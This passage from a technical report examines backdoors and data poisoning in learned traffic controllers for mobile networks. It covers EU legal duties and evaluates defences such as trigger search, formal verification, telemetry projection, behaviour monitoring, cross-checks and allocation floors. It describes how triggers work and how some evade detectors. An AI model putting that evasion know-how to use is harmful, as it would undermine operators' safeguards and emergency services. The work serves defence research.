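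The wider reading starts from the definition in Article 3 as adopted in 2024, which also includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A controller could do that by giving too little capacity to a slice used by ambulances or by shutting down the UPFs carrying emergency calls. The Rogers outage showed that a core failure can cut people off from emergency services. Supporters of this reading can add that recitals help to interpret a law's articles but cannot override them.

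The narrow reading seems stronger for a forecaster that only trims spare capacity on ordinary links, especially if a fixed rule guarantees a minimum capacity, while the wider reading seems stronger for a controller whose stated purpose includes protecting emergency traffic. The stated purpose matters because the category covers systems *intended* as safety components, so an operator could change an existing controller's classification by giving it a new purpose.

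If a controller is high-risk, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires it to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour. Where appropriate, its developer must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, corrupted pre-trained components and misleading inputs. The article sets no maximum poisoning rate or minimum test. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An example is a traffic forecaster that reserves too little capacity and then learns from the capped traffic. An operator that builds its own controller takes on the developer's duties as well as the user's.

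According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the critical infrastructure category. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining on new traffic could count as such a change.

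Even when a telecom operator's controller falls outside the high-risk category, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires the operator to manage risks to its networks and suppliers, in the core and backhaul as well as the RAN. The directive does not mention data poisoning, so operators and national regulators have to decide whether a corrupted training set is one of those risks.

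## Experiments with defences

An operator can look for a backdoor when it buys a controller, limit the damage when it deploys it, and check each decision afterwards. The experiments on RAN traffic showed that filters and robust averaging can keep some false data out of training, so the defences below mostly concern already-trained models. Researchers have tested these defences on video games, simulated robots and RAN controllers, but not on a controller in the core or backhaul.

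### Why a good test score proves little

An accuracy test measures average performance on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor leaves that performance almost unchanged. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoored player for the game Pong that won every point in clean tests. When the trigger occasionally appeared on the screen, the player won only about half the points.

Methods that inspect the model itself usually need its weights, clean data or both. Neural Cleanse, for example, tries to reconstruct the trigger, and BIRD removes the neurons that react to it. An operator who buys a controller as a sealed program has no weights to inspect. Repairing a model can also make it perform worse. In the game Breakout, Neural Cleanse cut a backdoored player's normal score from 22.9 to 8.2.

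A backdoor may be in the software around a model rather than in its weights, so an operator has to inspect both. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, put the harmful behaviour in a separate policy and added an ordinary if-statement that switched to it when the trigger appeared. Four older detectors then did no better than chance at telling triggered steps from clean ones.

Plan2Cleanse requires a simulator but not weights or clean data. The defender takes the attacker's role, tries sequences of inputs on the suspect controller, and extends the sequences that hurt its performance most. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulated RAN, where the controller assigned phones to base stations and set transmission power. One malicious phone could activate the backdoor with a sequence of signal measurements.

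When the backdoor responded readily to its trigger, the search found a working trigger in 94% of attempts. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second model to activate the backdoor, did about as well. When the backdoor rarely responded, the search succeeded in 73.5% of attempts and PolicyCleanse in 12.1%. The search found no triggers in clean models.

Repeating the search should help. One attempt misses a backdoor 26.5% of the time, so if attempts were independent, three would all miss it only about 2% of the time. But success varied a lot, so some backdoors are probably much harder to find than others. The search also detects only harm that the simulator scores. If a core simulator scored delay and throughput but not power, a backdoor that kept idle UPFs running would go undetected.

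### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification treats a neural network as a set of equations and checks whether any input in a chosen range breaks a stated rule. One useful rule for a slice controller is that more demand never lowers the allocation. If $\pi(x)$ is the allocation for input $x$, and $e_i$ stands for an increase in the demand input alone, the rule is

$$\pi(x) - \pi(x + s\,e_i) \le d \quad \text{for all } x \in X \text{ and } 0 \le s \le \epsilon$$

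$X$ is the range of inputs, $\epsilon$ is the largest increase considered, and $d$ is the largest drop the operator will tolerate.

The two-input controller from the theory section shows how a proof can cover a whole range. Its inputs are the delays $a$ and $b$ on two backhaul paths, and the matching rule is that a higher delay never lowers the slice's share of the link. The hidden unit is either off or on, which gives two cases:

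- If $a + b \le 1.9$, the unit is off and the share is always 0.6, so the rule holds.
- If $a + b > 1.9$, the share is $0.6 - 5(a + b - 1.9)$, which falls by 0.05 each time a delay rises by 0.01. The rule fails.

A solver would return an example of the failure, such as delays of 0.96 and 0.96, where raising one delay to 0.97 cuts the share from 0.50 to 0.45. The operator would then find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The two cases cover every pair of delays, including those between the 10,201 grid points in the earlier test.

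Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, checked rules of this form on an MLP that allocates radio capacity to slices in a RAN. The MLP has 19 inputs, two or three hidden layers of 32 units, and 15 or 30 possible allocations. They tested three rules other than the demand rule itself: higher demand from other slices must not raise a slice's allocation, a worse radio signal must not lower it, and tiny changes in the inputs must not change it much.

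Each check compares two copies of the controller, one with the original input and one with the altered input. With two hidden layers, the copies together contain 128 units that can each be on or off, giving about $3 \times 10^{38}$ combinations. Solvers calculate limits on each unit's input to rule out most of these combinations. For the model with 15 allocations, the researchers also split each of the first two rules into 28 questions, one for every forbidden pair of allocations, and gave each solver ten minutes per question.

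One solver resolved every query about the two-layer models. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by no more than a thousandth of their range could move one model's allocation from 3 units to 29. Nobody had planted a backdoor in that model, so a broken rule does not prove tampering, though an operator would still want to fix such a controller.

A model can also pass the check and still contain a backdoor. For the 15-allocation model, the check counted only changes of at least 8 units as violations and let the input move by only 0.01 at a time. A backdoor that removed 7 units for each 0.01 would pass, yet it could take the model from the highest allocation to the lowest with an input change of 0.02. A smaller tolerance would catch this backdoor but would also flag more of the harmless irregularities in ordinary models.

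The range of inputs checked matters as much as the tolerance. Zangooei and colleagues also checked a controller that sets the sending rate of internet traffic. It satisfied all three of its rules when every input stayed within the middle 70% of its range, but violated all three over the full range. With nine inputs, that restriction covers only about 4% of the possible combinations. A trigger made of extreme readings, like the one in the two-input controller, would lie in the other 96%.

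These checks are harder on larger controllers. Halving the width of a video-streaming controller's layers cut the number of unanswered questions by about 45% and barely affected its performance, which is a good reason to buy the smallest controller that does the job. The method also requires actions that have an order, so rules about "more" and "less" do not apply to a policy that picks one of 12 UPFs.

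### Removing the trigger from the telemetry

Once a controller is running, an operator can clean its inputs instead of examining the model. Suppose a controller reads the load on a backhaul link from counters at both ends. The two readings normally rise and fall together, so clean data lie along a line. Say this line passes through the average, (4, 4), and the true reading, (5, 5). A trigger that adds 1 to the first counter and subtracts 1 from the second changes the reading to (6, 4). Moving that point to the nearest point on the line removes the trigger and restores (5, 5).

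Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, do the same with RAN telemetry in 160 dimensions: eight measurements, such as bitrate and signal strength, over 20 time steps. They record clean telemetry, calculate its average $\mu$, and find the 20 directions in which it varies most. If the columns of $U$ hold these directions, the controller receives

$$\hat{s} = \mu + UU^\top (s - \mu)$$

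instead of the original input $s$. When an attacker adds a trigger $\Delta$, the projected part becomes

$$UU^\top (s + \Delta - \mu) = UU^\top (s - \mu) + UU^\top \Delta$$

The last term is zero if the trigger is at right angles to all 20 directions, and the controller then receives the same input as it would without the attack. Any part of the trigger that lies along those directions reaches the controller. In the example with two counters, subtracting 3 from both readings gives (2, 2). The projection does not change this point because it is already on the line, like a reading from a quiet hour.

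The main experiment used recorded data from the Colosseum emulator to test the projection against four attacks: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. The projection restored all the performance lost to each attack. However, the researchers had removed the part of every trigger that lay along the clean directions, in both training and testing, so the experiment's design guaranteed that the condition for success was met.

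They then repeated the test with the complete triggers, which lowered the bitrate and raised the error rate much as a poor radio connection would.

| Attack | Size of the part outside the clean directions, relative to the whole trigger | Lost performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

A detector based on the same projection also failed against the last three attacks. It raises an alarm when an input lies far from the clean directions, but some triggered inputs were closer to them than clean inputs. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild clean telemetry, recovered at least 94% of the lost performance in all four cases. It can follow both straight and curved patterns in the data.

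Even the full recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The controller could only maintain or degrade service, so a program that ignored the telemetry and always maintained service would have done just as well. Most of the measured damage also came from a penalty that the researchers attached to the harmful action. Without the penalty, the score under attack was −0.16 instead of −4.91. A controller that chooses among many allocations needs much more detail from its inputs, and the projection might remove some of that detail.

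The defence depends on clean recordings that do not contain the trigger. When 10% of the recorded data contained the complete BadRL trigger, recovery from that attack fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger had become one of the "normal" directions. An operator could easily use contaminated recordings by mistake if an intruder had been altering its telemetry for months.

The method and its guarantee come from Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, if the trigger lies entirely outside the clean directions, the protected controller performs nearly as well as the best possible one. In the form that Uddin and colleagues give, its total reward falls short by at most

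$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d} \lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

$L$ limits how sharply the controller reacts to its inputs, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of clean data along the discarded directions, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from limited clean data. In the RAN data, keeping 80 directions still discarded a total variance of 0.69. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, the first term is about 8,300, but the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 100. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for this controller, though it explains why the method can work.

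This weakness was known before anyone tried the method on a RAN. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) reports that Bharti and colleagues' defence stopped a simple trigger in Breakout but missed one that resembled normal game images. For a core or backhaul forecaster, the dangerous trigger would be a traffic pattern that looks ordinary, such as an unusually quiet evening.

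### Watching what the controller does

Other defences look for unusual decisions. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, use the probabilities that a policy gives to its possible actions. From clean runs, they calculate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each action's probability $p_k$, and then score every new decision:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

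Suppose a policy normally gives two paths probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities swap, both terms are 16 and so is the score, far above the usual value of about 1. After five high scores in a row, the software starts overriding the policy half of the time, using the most common action at that point in clean runs instead.

In the game Seaquest, an attack cut the average score from 1,663 to 141, and the defence BehaviorGuard brought it back to 1,656. BehaviorGuard needed 19 minutes of preparation and made the games take 18% longer to run. All the tests used games and simulated robots.

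The five-decision wait would matter more in a slow controller. If a policy acts every five minutes and a trigger lasts an hour, the first four of the 12 bad decisions go through and the software replaces about half of the other eight, so about eight still take effect. The method also does not apply directly to a forecaster that outputs a single number, because there are no action probabilities to compare. A controller that retrains every night would need a new baseline each time, and that baseline could include the attack.

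Plan2Cleanse can also protect a running controller. If an input is close to a trigger that the earlier search found, the software simulates several alternative actions and takes the best one. In the simulated RAN, this kept the data rate at about 95% of normal or better. Each correction took 26 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for most xApps but not for those that must respond within 10 milliseconds. The delay would be negligible for a capacity forecast made every five minutes. The software does not intervene if the search missed the trigger.

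PolicyGuard learns which actions normally follow which states and flags unusual combinations. It caught 75–80% of triggered steps in tests against Q-Incept in two Atari games, and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would raise about 29 false alarms a day for a controller that acts every five minutes.

Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who had a copy of the detector and chose harmful actions that the detector scored as normal. The backdoor did not work at the usual poisoning rate of 20%. It worked at rates above 40%, but the player became noticeably worse at the game and the detector's scores rose well above normal.

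That is encouraging, but the attacker wanted the player to lose, which is hard to achieve with normal-looking moves. An attacker who wants to leave a backhaul link short of capacity only needs the controller to allocate slightly less than demand, which may look entirely normal.

| Defence | What the operator needs | Where researchers tested it | Test against an attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
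| ORAN-DEFEND | Control of the inputs, clean telemetry | Recorded RAN data | None as such, but it failed against three triggers that resembled normal variation |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities, clean runs | Games and simulated robots | None; left to future work |
| Plan2Cleanse | Queries to the controller, a simulator | Simulated RAN, games and simulated robots | None in the main experiments |
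| PolicyGuard | States and actions from 20,000 clean runs | Games and simulated robots | Yes, in two simulated contests |

A formal proof doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, but it covers only the stated rule and range, and only the model that the operator runs.

### Cross-checking the inputs

Ordinary software can check telemetry against independent measurements before the controller uses it. Traffic that a UPF sends to a group of base stations crosses the backhaul to reach them, so counters at the UPF, the backhaul routers and the base stations should roughly agree. If the routers report 4 Gbit/s while the UPF and the base stations report 6 Gbit/s, the software can reject the routers' figure.

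The operator can match the permitted disagreement to the spare capacity. Suppose it reserves the forecast plus a margin $m$, and the forecast rises and falls in proportion to the readings. A reading that is too low by a share $t$ then causes no shortage as long as

$$(1 - t)(1 + m) \ge 1$$

With a margin of 10%, $t$ can be as high as 9.1%. An error small enough to pass the check would then be too small to leave the link short of capacity. This does not hold for a backdoored model, whose forecast can collapse after a tiny change in its input.

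However, real measurements can disagree even when a network is healthy. Based on the figures Krentsel and colleagues reported for a healthy cloud network, a limit of 9.1% would flag between 5% and 25% of the links. An operator would have to wait to see whether a disagreement persists, or compare many links at once, as their system does.

ORAN-DEFEND gives some evidence that relationships between measurements are worth checking. Uddin and colleagues trained a small MLP on features such as the ratios between radio measurements, and it separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly, even for the three attacks that defeated the projection. But it learned from labelled examples of the triggers, which an operator would not have. Cross-checks also cannot catch junk traffic that was really sent, or counters that an intruder has falsified so that they agree with each other.

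### A floor under the allocation

An operator can also limit what the controller is allowed to do. If ordinary software guarantees a slice a floor of $m$ Gbit/s and the model outputs $c$, the slice receives the larger of the two. When demand is $D$, the shortage is

$$\max(0,\; D - \max(m, c)) \;\le\; \max(0,\; D - m)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $c$, so the limit holds whatever the model outputs and whatever the attacker knows about it.

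Suppose a slice needs 6 Gbit/s for four peak hours, 4 Gbit/s for twelve daytime hours and 1 Gbit/s for eight hours at night. A healthy controller reserves 10% more than demand, for a total of 88 Gbit/s-hours a day. The table compares several floors, assuming that a backdoor makes the controller output zero at the peak.

| Floor | Capacity reserved on a normal day (Gbit/s-hours) | Extra capacity | Shortage at the peak under attack |
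|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | None | 6 Gbit/s |
| 3 Gbit/s all day | 103.2 | 17% | 3 Gbit/s |
| 5 Gbit/s all day | 126.4 | 44% | 1 Gbit/s |
| 5 at the peak, 3.5 in the daytime, 0.8 at night | 88.0 | None | 1 Gbit/s |

A constant floor wastes capacity mostly at night. The floor in the last row wastes none on a normal day because it is always below what the healthy controller would reserve. It wastes some on a public holiday, when peak demand might be only 3 Gbit/s and the controller could otherwise have reserved 3.3 Gbit/s. The operator also has to choose the hourly floors from trustworthy records. If the software recalculated them from the same poisoned history that the model uses, they would fall along with the forecast.

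Floors also limit over-provisioning on a shared link. If one slice on a 10 Gbit/s link has a floor of 3 Gbit/s, the model can never give another slice more than 7 Gbit/s. The floors must add up to no more than the link's capacity, and unused capacity from one slice should remain available to the others.

Limiting how fast an allocation can change gives engineers time to react. If the allocation can fall by at most 0.5 Gbit/s every five minutes, a backdoor needs 70 minutes to cut it from 6.6 Gbit/s to zero, although the link is already short of capacity after ten minutes. The same limit on increases would delay a genuine rise from 4.4 to 6.6 Gbit/s by 25 minutes, so it makes sense to let allocations rise quickly and fall slowly, which also dampens oscillation.

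For a policy that chooses servers, the equivalent is a list of acceptable servers. For example, software outside the UPF policy of Soliman and colleagues could reject any server that lacks capacity or doesn't meet a session's requirements. The policy could still pick the worst acceptable server, and the check would depend on accurate telemetry about each one.

### Staged release and the return to a fixed rule

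A cautious operator would first run a new controller alongside the old system without letting it act, then give it control of a few links, and then more. If it starts with 2% of the links, an ordinary fault affects only those. A backdoor can stay dormant until the controller runs everywhere, so a staged rollout protects mainly against unintentional errors and poisoning that doesn't plant a backdoor. Keeping some links permanently on a fixed rule would also limit the damage from a backdoor, and would show every day whether the rule still works.

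When a check fails, the software can switch a link to a fallback rule. The closest defence in the experiments is BehaviorGuard, which replaces suspicious actions with typical ones. For a backhaul link, a schedule based on the time of day would be a reasonable fallback. A simpler forecast from the same telemetry would be a poor one, because the false readings that distorted the model's output could also distort the forecast.

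The cost of switching to a fallback depends mostly on how often the detector raises false alarms. If the fallback costs 140% to 400% more than the model, as fixed-margin forecasts did in tests by Bega and colleagues, using it 1% of the time raises the average cost by 1.4% to 4%. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of decisions, as PolicyGuard did in two games, would raise it by 14% to 40%, enough that few operators would keep the detector switched on.

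### The energy cost of mitigation

Defences also use electricity. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* measures how much one method uses. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among them. A false sample goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The experiment classified everyday images and used no network data.

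With 15 models, accuracy stayed around 80%. The attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of its targets at poisoning rates up to 15%, but on 28% of them at a rate of 40%. Training 500 models instead of 15 used over 200 watt-hours more, an increase of more than 10%, and accuracy fell to about 50%. The poisoning rate had no clear effect on energy use.

The 10% is the difference in energy use between two versions of the defence. The published comparison does not include an unprotected model's energy use, so it does not show how much energy the defence adds. The 10% also cannot be assumed to hold for a small traffic forecaster, which needs far less computing than an image classifier.

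Voting might not help such a forecaster much anyway. In the earlier example of a half hour falsified every evening for a week, dividing the data at random among 15 models would give each model about three of the 42 false samples, and on average fewer than one model would receive none. About 12% of a typical model's records for that half hour would still be false, so most of the models would learn the same low forecast and outvote the rest.
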